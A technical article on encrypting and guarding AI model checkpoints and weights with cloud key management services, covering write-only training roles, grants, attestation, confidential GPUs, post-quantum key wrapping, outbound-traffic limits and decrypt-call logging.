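| Download a shard from the same run | Works | Works | Works |

The service condition adds little by itself. S3 doesn't give readers the wrapped data keys it stores, so the intruder normally has nothing to send to the KMS. The condition matters if the same wrapping key also protects shards encrypted client-side, which is a bad arrangement in any case.

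The address condition achieves the main purpose, which is to stop the job from decrypting checkpoints from earlier runs and other models. The job can still decrypt its own run's shards. Removing the role's permission to read the bucket would stop it from downloading them, but that protection would depend on the storage permissions, and the key is meant to protect checkpoints when those permissions are wrong.

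This method needs a separate role for each run, and the key policy's general denial of decryption must exempt that role. S3 Bucket Keys must be off, or the address condition won't work. The conditions are still worth using for a team that already relies on server-side encryption, because they take an afternoon to set up and require no changes to the training code.

### Requesting data keys without the right to unwrap them

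With client-side encryption, GenerateDataKey is enough for a file of any size. S3 receives ciphertext and never needs the data key underneath.

The job saves each shard with envelope encryption, using a new data key each time and labels for the run and training step. When someone needs the checkpoint, a different identity makes the decrypt call.

An intruder in the training job can generate any number of new data keys, but none of them can decrypt existing data. If the intruder finds an old shard and its wrapped data key, the KMS will not unwrap the key for the job.

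The job is unable to read its saved checkpoints only if it uses a fresh data key for every shard and erases each key after use. A program that requested one data key at the start and kept it in memory for three months could decrypt every shard it had saved. The key policy and permissions would look correct, but the KMS log would contain one data key request where there should be thousands.

The job must also lack the right to re-encrypt from the key, which would get around the restriction.

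S3 adds its own encryption on top of the client's. If that outer layer uses a KMS key, a multipart upload again needs Decrypt permission, but only for the outer key. The developer can safely allow this if the two layers use different wrapping keys, because removing the outer layer reveals only the client's ciphertext.

### Encrypting to a public key

The job can also save checkpoints without contacting the KMS by using public-key encryption, in which anyone with the public key can encrypt data but only the private key can decrypt it. The developer can copy the public key to every training machine while the private key stays in the KMS. AWS notes that other parties can use such a public key outside its KMS, but that decryption still requires a call to the KMS.

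With RSA, a long-established public-key method, saving works like this:

1. A key administrator creates a key pair in the KMS and puts the public key in the job's configuration.
2. For each shard, the job generates a random data key on its own machine.
3. It encrypts the shard with the data key and the data key with the public key.
4. It erases the plain data key and uploads the rest.
5. A loading identity sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, which checks its right to decrypt and unwraps the data key with the private key.

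A 32-byte data key fits easily. With a 3,072-bit RSA key and the usual padding, the limit is 318 bytes.

ML-KEM, a newer standard designed to resist quantum computers, works slightly differently. The job doesn't choose the secret. It runs an operation called encapsulation on the public key, which produces a random 32-byte secret S and a ciphertext W from which only the private key can recover S:

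(S, W) = Encapsulate(public key)

data key = Derive(S, labels)

C = Enc(data key, shard)

To load the shard, an identity calls the KMS to decapsulate W and recover S, then derives the same data key. The derivation includes the run and step, so the wrong labels produce the wrong data key and decryption fails. This replaces part of what the encryption context did.

On 28 July 2026, Etemad (2026) announced that ML-KEM was generally available in Google's KMS. W takes between 1,088 and 1,568 bytes, according to Google Cloud's *Key encapsulation mechanisms*. The W values for a checkpoint of 2,048 shards total about 3 MB at most, compared with 14 TB of weights and optimiser state. AWS lists RSA keys of 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 bits for public-key encryption in its own KMS.

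A job with only a public key needs no KMS credentials, so an attacker can't steal any from it. It can keep saving checkpoints during a KMS outage, and it uses none of the account's request quota. The design also suits a developer who rents processors from a company other than the one that runs the KMS.

Public-key encryption has some drawbacks. The KMS has no record of saves, and disabling the key pair doesn't stop them. AWS doesn't accept an encryption context with public-key encryption, so the key policy can't use labels to limit a reader to one run, and the developer needs a separate key pair for each run. S3 can't encrypt the checkpoints this way, because its server-side encryption supports only symmetric keys, which encrypt and decrypt with the same secret.

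An attacker who can edit the job's configuration, but can't get into the machines, could also replace the developer's public key with their own. The attacker, but not the developer, could then decrypt every later checkpoint. A careful attacker would wrap each data key under both public keys, so that restarts still worked. The job should compare the public key with a fingerprint controlled by someone who can't edit the configuration, for example one built into the signed program that launches the job.

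I would expect most developers who already train on AWS or Google Cloud to be better off requesting data keys from the KMS.

The labels and the log then work as usual, and there is no need to choose a public-key algorithm, a choice that became an open question in December 2026.

### Permissions on AWS, Google Cloud and Vault

The same separation is possible in HashiCorp Vault, which manages keys and passwords and can run on a developer's own machines. Vault's policies apply to paths, and the name of the wrapping key is part of the path. In the table, each run has its own key, named after the run.

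| System | Job that requests or wraps data keys | Job with a public key | Identity that loads checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | GenerateDataKey | None | Decrypt |
| Google Cloud KMS | CryptoKey Encrypter role | None | CryptoKey Decrypter role, or the right to decapsulate for ML-KEM |
| Vault | "update" on transit/datakey/plaintext/run-0417 | None | "update" on transit/decrypt/run-0417 |

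Each system has a convenient setting that grants permission to decrypt along with permission to encrypt. The standard AWS policy statement for key users includes Decrypt. Google Cloud has a combined Encrypter/Decrypter role alongside the two separate ones, and a Vault policy for "transit/*" allows encryption and decryption with every key. On Google Cloud, the choice of role also makes no difference if Cloud Storage does the encryption, because its service agent uses the key for everyone.

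One extra KMS call can test whether the job is write-only. After saving a shard, the job calls the KMS to unwrap the data key it just stored. If the call succeeds, the job isn't write-only.

### Restarts

A job that can't read its own checkpoints can't recover from a crash without help. Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 processors, failed unexpectedly about every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of processors, a run on 100,000 would fail 47 times a day. That is about as often as the example job saves, and too often for people to approve each restart by hand.

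The remedy is a separate restoring identity that can decrypt only the current run's checkpoints. On AWS, the key policy can enforce this limit with the TrainingRun label. After a crash, the cluster management software starts a small loading program under this identity. The program loads the last good checkpoint into the machines' memory and exits, and the training code then starts under its write-only role.

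A run that begins from another model's checkpoint needs a second permission for that first load. The developer can remove this permission once the new run has saved its own checkpoint, because every later restart will use that one.

The protection this separation provides depends on where the loading program runs. If the program runs on the training machines, the separation stops an intruder who has stolen the training role's credentials or planted code in the training process. But an intruder with full control of a machine can wait for the next crash, or cause one, and take what the loading program uses. At Llama 3's failure rate, the wait would average about three hours.

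The intruder would gain nothing from other runs, but could use the restoring identity to decrypt all 2,048 shards of this one, even though a machine in the example holds only 8 in memory. To limit this access, the developer can restrict the restoring identity to a separate server that unwraps the data keys and sends each training machine only the keys for its own shards. The server has to know which machine needs which shards, and the assignment changes when a job restarts on a different number of processors.

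That is a fair amount of extra software, and a small team can reasonably do without it. If the training role can decrypt only the checkpoints from its own run, every other model is still protected.

### Overwritten and corrupted checkpoints

An intruder who can't read old checkpoints may still be able to destroy them. On S3, permission to upload a file includes permission to replace one with the same name. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because a compromised job can encrypt meaningless data and upload it as valid shards. Google Cloud Storage is safer because its Object Creator role lets a job add files but not replace or delete them.

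With object versioning enabled, S3 keeps the old file when a new one is saved under the same name. The training role should not have permission to delete old versions. A program that loads a checkpoint gets the newest version unless it specifies another, so after an attack someone has to point it to the right one.

A retention lock goes further by preventing anyone from deleting a version before a set date. An upload request can set the lock, according to AWS's documentation, but it is better to withhold that permission from the training role. Otherwise, an intruder could lock petabytes of junk data for years at the developer's expense. The bucket can instead apply a default lock, or a separate identity can lock chosen files without permission to read or decrypt them.

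Locking every checkpoint is expensive. The example job writes 672 TB a day, so a seven-day lock would keep 4.7 PB in storage, for about $100,000 a month if S3 charges roughly two cents per GB per month. Locking one checkpoint a day for 30 days would keep 420 TB, for around $9,000 a month. After an attack, the run might lose a day's work, which is much better than starting again.

Neither measure protects a file if someone deletes its wrapping key, or detects whether an intruder corrupted a checkpoint before the job saved it. If an intruder altered the weights slightly a week ago, the last seven locked checkpoints may all contain the change. The only real defence is to keep some older checkpoints and test them as the run goes on.

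### Signing checkpoints

A signature lets a loading program check who produced a checkpoint. This matters most with public-key wrapping, because anyone with the public key and write access to storage can create shards that decrypt without errors.

Signing every shard separately would leave an attacker free to mix shards from different saves, so it is better to sign a list:

1. Each machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every encrypted shard and its wrapped data key.
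2. One machine collects the hashes in a list with the run's name and the training step.
3. The job asks the KMS to sign a hash of the list with a signing key.
4. Before decrypting anything, the loading program checks the signature and then each shard against the list.

For 2,048 shards, the hashes take 64 KiB, and the whole checkpoint needs one signing call. The hashes cover the encrypted files, so a program without decrypt permission can check a whole archive. The order in step 4 also matters because opening a malicious Pickle file is dangerous.

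An old checkpoint still has a valid signature. To stop an attacker from passing it off as the latest, the cluster's software has to keep its own record of the last completed step.

An intruder who controls the training job can have the KMS sign anything. The job's signature shows where a checkpoint came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are sound. A developer can require the evaluation job to add a second signature, which the training role can't produce, before the weights go to the inference servers.

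### The December 2026 warning and stolen copies

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected algorithms. They described the weaknesses as mathematical and not an immediate threat to the public, and said the findings did not extend to the post-quantum standards from the US agency NIST, which include ML-KEM. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

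Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move.

Specialists have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used type of public-key cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for them but still accepted RSA as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's older guidance already preferred RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits and a larger curve. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out an oddity that favours Valsorda's reading.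 The NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old systems but doesn't extend this to P-256, a 256-bit curve that normally ranks as equal to 3,072-bit RSA.

That is decent evidence against the small curves, but it doesn't rule out a problem with RSA. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using either is affected.

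The danger with public-key wrapping is that a thief could copy the encrypted shards and their wrapped data keys now and work out the private key from the public key later. That one private key would unwrap the data keys for every checkpoint of the run without a decrypt call, so neither the key policy nor disabling or deleting the key would stop the thief.

The official reassurance is also weaker for model weights than for most data. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" could describe an attack that only a few organisations can afford, and Garrett says he has no idea what one would cost. A government might well pay for such an attack to get a model worth tens of millions of dollars, even if the price is too high to justify attacking most other data.

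Developers should therefore stop wrapping data keys with a 256-bit curve alone. RSA is tolerable for a short time, for checkpoints that will be worthless within months. New designs should use ML-KEM, or X-Wing, which combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve so that an attacker has to break both. Google Cloud recommends this kind of hybrid for most purposes.

Existing checkpoints need new wrapped data keys, and the developer has to delete the old ones. Versioning and retention locks make this harder because they preserve the old wrapped keys too. Storing wrapped keys in small files separate from the locked shards makes them easier to delete. These steps don't protect a copy that a thief already has.

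Nothing in the joint statement suggests a problem with 256-bit AES, the symmetric encryption that AWS KMS uses by default to wrap data keys. The recommended post-quantum standards replace public-key methods and leave AES in place. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, but the attack doesn't affect the full version in use.

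A job that requests data keys from the KMS still relies on public-key cryptography to protect its network connections. These connections carry the plaintext data key and, with server-side encryption, the weights. Someone who recorded the traffic could read both after breaking the key exchange. AWS supports a hybrid key exchange with ML-KEM for its KMS, but the job's software has to support it too. The developer should also check the connections to storage, including those that old upload tools make.

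## Giving restarting jobs and inference servers the right to decrypt

A restarting job needs to decrypt a checkpoint for a few minutes, and an inference server needs to decrypt the weights only while loading them. A developer can give each a standing right to decrypt, which stays in the key policy even when nothing is loading, or the software that launches jobs can create the right when a job starts and remove it when the job ends. On AWS, the software would do this with a grant, which lasts until someone retires or revokes it.

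### When a temporary right is worth having

Suppose a training run crashes eight times a day and takes ten minutes to restore its weights each time. If the identity that restores them has a standing right to decrypt, anyone who steals its credentials can decrypt the run's checkpoints all day. Issuing a grant for each restore instead reduces that window to 80 minutes, or about 6 per cent of the day. The reduction is greater for an evaluation job that runs once a week.

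Granting the right to decrypt only while a server loads protects inference checkpoints much less if the servers share a role. In the trillion-parameter example, servers start 500 times a day and take at least 160 seconds to load. Loading therefore takes at least 80,000 server-seconds out of the 86,400 seconds in a day, so on average about one server is loading at any moment. A thief with the shared role's credentials would rarely have to wait long for a grant. Unless each server has its own role, a standing right with tight conditions is simpler and about as safe.

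Temporary rights also make the launcher more powerful, because it must be able to create grants. The corrected key policy doesn't let anyone create them, so the developer would have to add an exception for the launcher. The developer should still keep the policy's general denial of decryption.

If the launcher crashes before it revokes a grant, the right to decrypt remains in force. A small program should regularly compare the grants on each key with the running jobs and revoke any grant whose job has ended. New grants can take a few seconds to take effect, so a program restoring a checkpoint should retry a denied call before giving up.

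### SageMaker's grants for chained jobs

Amazon SageMaker, AWS's managed training service, handles these grants itself for multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which a model works through tasks over several exchanges and learns from how well it did. Jobs can run in a chain, each resuming from the previous job's checkpoint.

Take a job called rl-07 that resumes from rl-06, with both using a customer-managed key. According to AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning*, access works like this:

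1. An engineer or a program asks SageMaker to start rl-07.
2. SageMaker uses the caller's credentials to create a write grant. This lets the service encrypt and decrypt rl-07's own checkpoints and temporary data.
3. SageMaker also creates a read grant, which lets the service decrypt rl-06's checkpoint but not write anything.
4. Each grant works only with a matching encryption context. The write grant requires rl-07's full name as the label, and the read grant requires rl-06's.
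5. When rl-07 completes, SageMaker retires both grants.

The service can't use these grants to decrypt a checkpoint from rl-05, even though the same wrapping key protects the checkpoints from all three jobs. The service also doesn't cache data keys, so no cached key remains after the grants end.

The grants cover only data stored inside SageMaker's platform, so this arrangement is less strict than it looks. SageMaker saves checkpoints and finished weights to the customer's own bucket through an execution role, which the customer provides and which keeps its rights between jobs. AWS's sample policy lets this role encrypt and decrypt with the key as long as the call comes through S3, whatever the job's name. A thief with the role's credentials and read access to the bucket could therefore download the output of every job that used the key. A separate execution role for each project, limited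 by label, would reduce the damage.

AWS also offers a key policy statement to "further restrict access" to the execution role and one other role. The statement only allows access, so it does not restrict anyone if the key still has the default statement that delegates to account policies.

### Who may create the grants

Because SageMaker acts with the caller's credentials, whoever starts a job needs permission to create grants. Without limits, that permission would let an engineer give anyone the right to decrypt. AWS's sample policy accepts a request only if the caller belongs to the customer's account, the request comes through SageMaker, and the grant is for an AWS service. These conditions prevent an engineer from using the permission to create a grant for their own role or an outside account.

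AWS advises a wildcard that covers every job in the account, because a caller who could create grants only with rl-07's label would be unable to start the job from rl-06. The read grant has to carry the earlier job's name.

The wildcard applies to creating grants, and each grant still names a single job. But a caller can now start a job that resumes from any earlier job's checkpoint, including another team's. If every job's name begins with its project's name, a pattern such as projectA-* should still let the project's jobs resume from its earlier checkpoints without giving them access to other projects' checkpoints.

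### Bedrock's grants for imported models

Giving the right to decrypt is harder for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, because an inference service has no set end. AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* describes two levels of grant for models that customers import, such as a customised Llama. A primary grant lasts as long as the model does. Bedrock uses it to create secondary grants for particular operations, such as importing the model or answering requests, and retires each one when the operation finishes.

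| Grant | What it allows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker write grant | Encrypting and decrypting the current job's data | When the job completes |
| SageMaker read grant | Decrypting the previous job's checkpoint | When the current job completes |
| Bedrock primary grant | Encrypting, decrypting and creating secondary grants | When the customer deletes the model |
| Bedrock secondary grant | Some or all of the primary grant's operations, except creating grants | When the operation finishes |

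The secondary grants limit what each part of Bedrock can do, but the primary grant is still a standing right to decrypt. The customer can revoke it at any time, after which Bedrock can't access the stored model.

A developer who runs their own servers can improve on this by giving the launcher permission to create grants but not to decrypt. To decrypt a checkpoint, a thief who took over the launcher would then also need to control a role that may receive a grant.

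### A policy statement for an inference server

This statement gives inference servers a standing right to decrypt one model's weights, under three limits:

```
{
  "Sid": "LoadModel07",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/inference-model-07"
  },
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "kms:EncryptionContext:Model": "model-07",
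      "aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-EXAMPLE"
    }
  }
}
```

"Principal" names the role that the servers use. The first condition requires the label Model = model-07 in the encryption context. The second requires the call to arrive through one network endpoint, a private connection between the company's cloud network and the KMS. In a key policy, the asterisk in the "Resource" line means only the key that the policy belongs to.

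The statement works with client-side encryption, where the server calls the KMS itself. With S3's server-side encryption, the endpoint condition would block every load.

| What the thief has | What stops the thief |
|---|---|
| Permission to read the storage, but no reader role | The role |
| The inference role's credentials, on a laptop outside the company | The endpoint |
| The inference role's credentials and another model's wrapped data key | The label |
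| The inference role's credentials, on another machine that can reach the endpoint | Nothing |
| Control of the program on an inference server | Nothing |
| Permission to change the key policy | Nothing |

The endpoint condition is probably the most valuable of the additions, because credentials are easy to steal. They turn up in logs, error reports and code repositories, and without this condition they work from anywhere. Its weakness is that many other machines on the company's network may be able to reach the endpoint, so the developer should give inference servers their own endpoint and block everything else from reaching it.

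None of these conditions distinguishes the approved inference program from a modified one running under the same role, so an engineer who can change the program can still get the weights.

### Checking the server's software before releasing a key

Attestation closes part of this gap. The hardware or the cloud provider signs a statement of what software a machine started with, and the KMS checks the statement before it unwraps a data key. On AWS, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the process uses NitroTPM, a security module that AWS provides for its virtual machines:

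1. The developer builds a machine image that contains the operating system and the inference program. The build also produces measurements, which are hashes of that software and its configuration.
2. A key administrator puts the expected measurements in the key policy.
3. A server starts from the image, and NitroTPM measures what it actually loads.
4. The server creates a key pair and requests a signed attestation document, which contains the measurements and the server's public key.
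5. The server sends the KMS a decrypt call with the wrapped data key, the label and the attestation document.
6. The KMS checks the signature on the document and compares its measurements with those in the policy. It also checks the role and any other conditions.
7. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it to the server's public key.
8. The server recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

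In the policy statement above, this takes one more condition:

```
"kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": "<expected hash>"
```

AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* confirms that the KMS denies a request that lacks an attestation document. For an ordinary start-up, AWS recommends also checking a second value, PCR12.

A thief who uses the role's credentials on an unapproved machine can no longer decrypt, even through the right endpoint. Copying an attestation document from a real server doesn't help either, because the KMS would encrypt its reply to that server's public key and leave empty the field that normally holds the plaintext data key.

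Attestation also stops an engineer from getting the weights just by editing the inference program. A changed program has different measurements, which someone has to approve in the policy before the program can decrypt the weights. But if the approver accepts every new hash without looking at the code behind it, the engineer can still get the weights after a short delay.

However, every software update needs a policy change. While the servers are moving to a new version, the policy has to accept both the old and new measurements. Somebody then has to remember to remove the old ones, especially if the update fixed a security flaw. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the launcher could start the flawed version and break into it.

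The condition also has no effect if another rule lets the same role decrypt without meeting it. The delegating statement in AWS's default key policy can allow this.

### What attestation does not measure

A measurement describes the server as it was at startup. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that changes made after launch affect the measurements only after a restart, and only if they survive it. A running inference server can therefore still produce a valid attestation document after an intruder breaks into it through a bug.

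A program can also match its expected measurements and still be unsafe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system for protecting virtual machines, notes that attestation proves what code a machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. If the approved program has a debugging page that prints memory, a server running that program will still pass attestation.

For this reason, the approved image should contain as little as possible. AWS describes an isolated configuration with no interactive access, in which even the customer's own administrators cannot reach the data being processed. An inference server set up this way is harder to repair because nobody can log in to inspect it, so operators usually shut it down and start another.

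### How AWS, Azure and Google Cloud differ

All three providers can make access to a key depend on attestation, but they hand over different things.

| Service | What the developer approves | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves and NitroTPM | Hashes of the enclave or machine image | The data key, encrypted to the server's public key |
| Azure secure key release | Facts about the virtual machine | The wrapping key itself, encrypted to the machine's public key |
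| Google Confidential Space | The hash of a program's container image and the state of its environment | Temporary credentials, with which it can ask the KMS for the plaintext data key |

#### AWS Nitro Enclaves

A Nitro Enclave is an isolated compartment inside an AWS virtual machine. All its traffic passes through the surrounding machine, which is a serious bottleneck for heavy workloads, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. An enclave is therefore a poor place to load 2 TB of weights, but would better suit the separate server that unwraps data keys for restarting training machines.

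NitroTPM is the better fit for the inference server itself. It can attest a whole virtual machine, including one with GPUs or other AI chips, and AWS made this feature generally available in September 2025 (AWS, 2025).

#### Azure secure key release

On Azure, the virtual machine sends evidence from its processor to Microsoft's attestation service, which returns a signed token. The machine presents the token to Key Vault, which checks the token's claims against the key's release policy. If the claims satisfy the policy, Key Vault exports the key, encrypted with a public key from the token. Microsoft states that a token is valid for eight hours, so its claims may be up to eight hours out of date.

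Exporting the key gives a machine much more access than a decrypt call does. If the released key wraps the data keys, the machine can unwrap all of them without contacting Key Vault again. Disabling the key later has no effect on that machine, and the log can't record which shards it opened. Developers who use this method should create a separate exportable key for each model and treat releasing that key as releasing the whole model.

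Microsoft's sample release policy requires a genuine AMD processor with memory protection and a virtual machine that complies with Azure's rules, but it doesn't check which program the machine is running. Access in the example depends just as much on the separate permission that lets one machine's identity request the key. Azure encrypts the exported key with RSA, so the December 2026 warning applies to anyone who might have recorded the response containing it.

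#### Google Confidential Space

Confidential Space runs a single container (a packaged program) on a locked-down system image. Google's attestation service issues a token that includes the container's hash. Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment* shows how a key's owner can then give the decrypter role to any workload with that hash, rather than to a named account.

In this design, the KMS returns the data key in plain form over an ordinary protected connection. A thief who copied the program's temporary credentials could presumably use them on another machine until they expired. In AWS's design, only the attested server can read the reply.

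Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* applies the idea to model weights. A fictional company, Primus, lets another, Secundus, run its model but not copy it. Primus specifies the approved container, the system image and the account that runs it. When Secundus substitutes a different container, Google rejects that container's credentials and the job can't load the model.

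Forgetting one condition can undo this. Google also provides a debug version of the system image, which lets the operator log in while the program runs. In a review for Google, the security firm NCC Group (2025) warned that customers connecting Confidential Space to AWS could easily leave out the check for a supported production image. A program on the debug image could then get the same access as one on the locked-down image. If that program loaded a model, the operator would have access to a machine with the decrypted weights in memory.

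### Confidential GPUs and their cost

Attestation shows what a machine is running, but the company that owns the machine might still read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to its GPUs and encrypts data moving to and between them.

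The GPU produces its own attestation report. In *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of such machines, a verifier checks this report together with the processor's evidence before it trusts the machine. Intel (2026) offers a combined check for machines with NVIDIA's H100 or B200 GPUs.

The protection used to be expensive, and on badly configured servers it still is. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without protection on one server with eight B200s:

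| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference, well configured | About 1 to 3% |
| Inference, standard software or unfavourable workloads | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending the GPU many small instructions, each of which takes at least 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, the step took 2.41 times as long with protection on. Bundling the instructions into one reduced that to 1.04 times.

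Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in a low figure, but other measurements were also low. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses below 10 per cent on an H100, and these losses fell as the GPU handled more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

Loading the weights shouldn't be a problem either. Protected copies to each GPU run at about 10 GB a second, or about 80 GB a second for eight GPUs if all can load at full speed. A 100-gigabit network connection delivers only 12.5 GB a second, so the download would take longer than the copying.

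The model's size is a bigger obstacle. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight hold 1.46 TB, less than the 2 TB of weights in the worked example. The model would fit at 8 bits per weight, but otherwise it has to be spread over several servers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers. Confidential Space has supported machines with a single H100 since April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*. But Google Cloud's confidential GPU machines can't be joined into clusters (*Supported configurations*, Google Cloud).

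That also rules out large training runs there. Even where clusters are possible, a 10 per cent loss on 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each would cost $48,000 a day. Confidential GPUs make most sense for inference on someone else's hardware.

Outsiders can check only part of NVIDIA's system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of the design, reports that most of the system is either inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs.

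### Physical attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge the evidence that attestation relies on. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the device cost under $1,000 to build, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000. Two other attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, also worked through the memory connection.

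Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time, so patterns in the traffic reveal secrets. Older Intel chips for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server versions protect up to 1 TB.

The researchers extracted a key that Intel processors use for attestation from machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and could use it to sign false reports for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for an unprotected GPU workload by presenting a report from a different computer. AMD's processors were also vulnerable to the memory attack.

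A key policy that relied on Intel's reports alone could then release a data key to a machine the attacker owns. The attacker would still need the inference role's credentials and a route to the network endpoint, so the policy should require attestation in addition to those conditions. AWS's KMS accepts only attestation documents signed by AWS, so a key taken from an Intel chip wouldn't be enough to forge one. Ritual's engineer points out that this requires trusting AWS, and that its system doesn't protect against an AWS insider with physical access.

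Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks, which both companies had already excluded beforehand. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't fix the memory encryption in existing chips with an update, and the essay reports that AMD planned no firmware changes. Confidential computing therefore protects a developer from a cloud provider's software and remote administrators, but much less from anyone who can open the server. A large provider's guarded buildings are a reasonable defence against physical attacks, but passing attestation isn't enough to make an unknown company safe to rent from.

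Researchers and chipmakers have since tried to prove who controls a machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors known to be in secure places. Intel has developed a way for owners to sign a statement about each of their machines, and AMD has a similar one for registered cloud providers. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) proposes a version that works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation signs the unique number of each processor it owns, and a verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

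A stolen attestation key doesn't defeat this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. But the check passes if the attacker can open a machine on the approved list. Protecting the weights therefore also depends on the organisation's guards, staff and suppliers.

On 11 August 2026, Google Cloud announced a vulnerability in the firmware behind Intel's protected virtual machines. Unlike the memory attacks, this kind of flaw can be patched, so a release policy should require a minimum firmware version where the provider allows it.

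### Plaintext weights in an authorised server's memory

The server must end up with weights it can use, however strict the conditions for decrypting them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU and allowing only authorised GPUs to decrypt them. This would keep plaintext weights out of the main processor's memory, but the GPU's memory would still hold them. An intruder inside the inference program could read them there without needing to contact the KMS.

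The remaining defence is to make the weights hard to move. An inference server receives and sends text, which is tiny compared with the model. A server that produced 10,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, would send 40 KB a second, or roughly 3.5 GB a day. If the network allowed no more than this, copying 2 TB of weights would take about 580 days, compared with 160 seconds over an unrestricted 100-gigabit connection.

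The developer needs to limit the total data sent by all servers as well as the amount sent by each, with an alarm set well below the total limit. With only a per-server limit, an intruder who controlled 500 servers could take a different part of the model from each and send out the full 2 TB in about 28 hours, or a 4-bit copy in seven. If that limit were close to normal traffic, the theft would crowd out answers to users, and somebody would notice. A limit ten times higher would be more comfortable for the engineers, but it would let the same intruder finish the full copy in under three hours.

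The limits on outgoing traffic have to be on network equipment that the server can't control, since an intruder could switch off any limit on the server itself. They should cover every route out, including software updates, error reports and logs. Anthropic is among the developers that restrict traffic this way.

Limiting the volume of outgoing data is harder on training clusters. The example job sends 14 TB to storage every half hour, so a stolen copy of the weights would be hard to notice. The developer has to limit where the data can go instead. It can set the storage network endpoint to block uploads to any bucket outside the company's own accounts, and run the training machines without any other internet connection.

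## Logging and reviewing decrypt calls

Suppose a thief steals an inference server's credentials and uses them from another machine inside the company's network. If the key policy doesn't require attestation, the thief's calls meet all its conditions, so the KMS will unwrap the model's data keys. The records of these calls look like those of any other server, except that no server was starting at the time. A developer can detect the misuse only by logging decrypt calls and comparing them with the jobs that should have made them.

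### Reading a decrypt record

AWS records KMS calls in CloudTrail, its logging service. This shortened record follows AWS's format, with invented values for a server that loads model-07 under client-side encryption:

```
"eventName": "Decrypt",
"eventTime": "2026-12-04T02:13:07Z",
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/inference-model-07/job-88213",
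  "sessionContext": {
    "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-12-04T02:11:40Z" }
  }
},
"sourceIPAddress": "10.0.4.17",
"vpcEndpointId": "vpce-EXAMPLE",
"requestParameters": {
  "keyId": "arn:aws:kms:us-west-2:111122223333:key/1234abcd-EXAMPLE",
  "encryptionContext": { "Model": "model-07", "File": "weights-0031" }
},
"responseElements": null,
"tlsDetails": { "keyExchange": "X25519MLKEM768" }
```

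The meanings below come from AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* and AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

| Field | Meaning | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| arn | The role, then the name of the session | Whoever assumes the role may be able to choose the session name |
| creationDate | When AWS issued the temporary credentials | Stolen credentials keep their original date |
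| eventTime | When the KMS completed the request, in UTC | The time comes from AWS's clock, which may differ from the developer's |
| sourceIPAddress and vpcEndpointId | The caller's network address and private endpoint | For a download through S3, the address is "AWS Internal" |
| keyId | The wrapping key | The record doesn't identify the data key |
| encryptionContext | The labels bound to the data key | The labels describe the file, and the reader can't add to them |
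| keyExchange | How the two sides agreed on a key for the connection | The field is missing if an AWS service made the call |

The last field has become more useful since the December 2026 warning. A developer can search it for calls that used an older key exchange, such as x25519, to find which jobs still need new software.

The log entry for a failed decrypt call includes an error code and a message, but no field confirms that a call succeeded. In one of AWS's examples, a caller named the wrong wrapping key and received the error "IncorrectKeyException".

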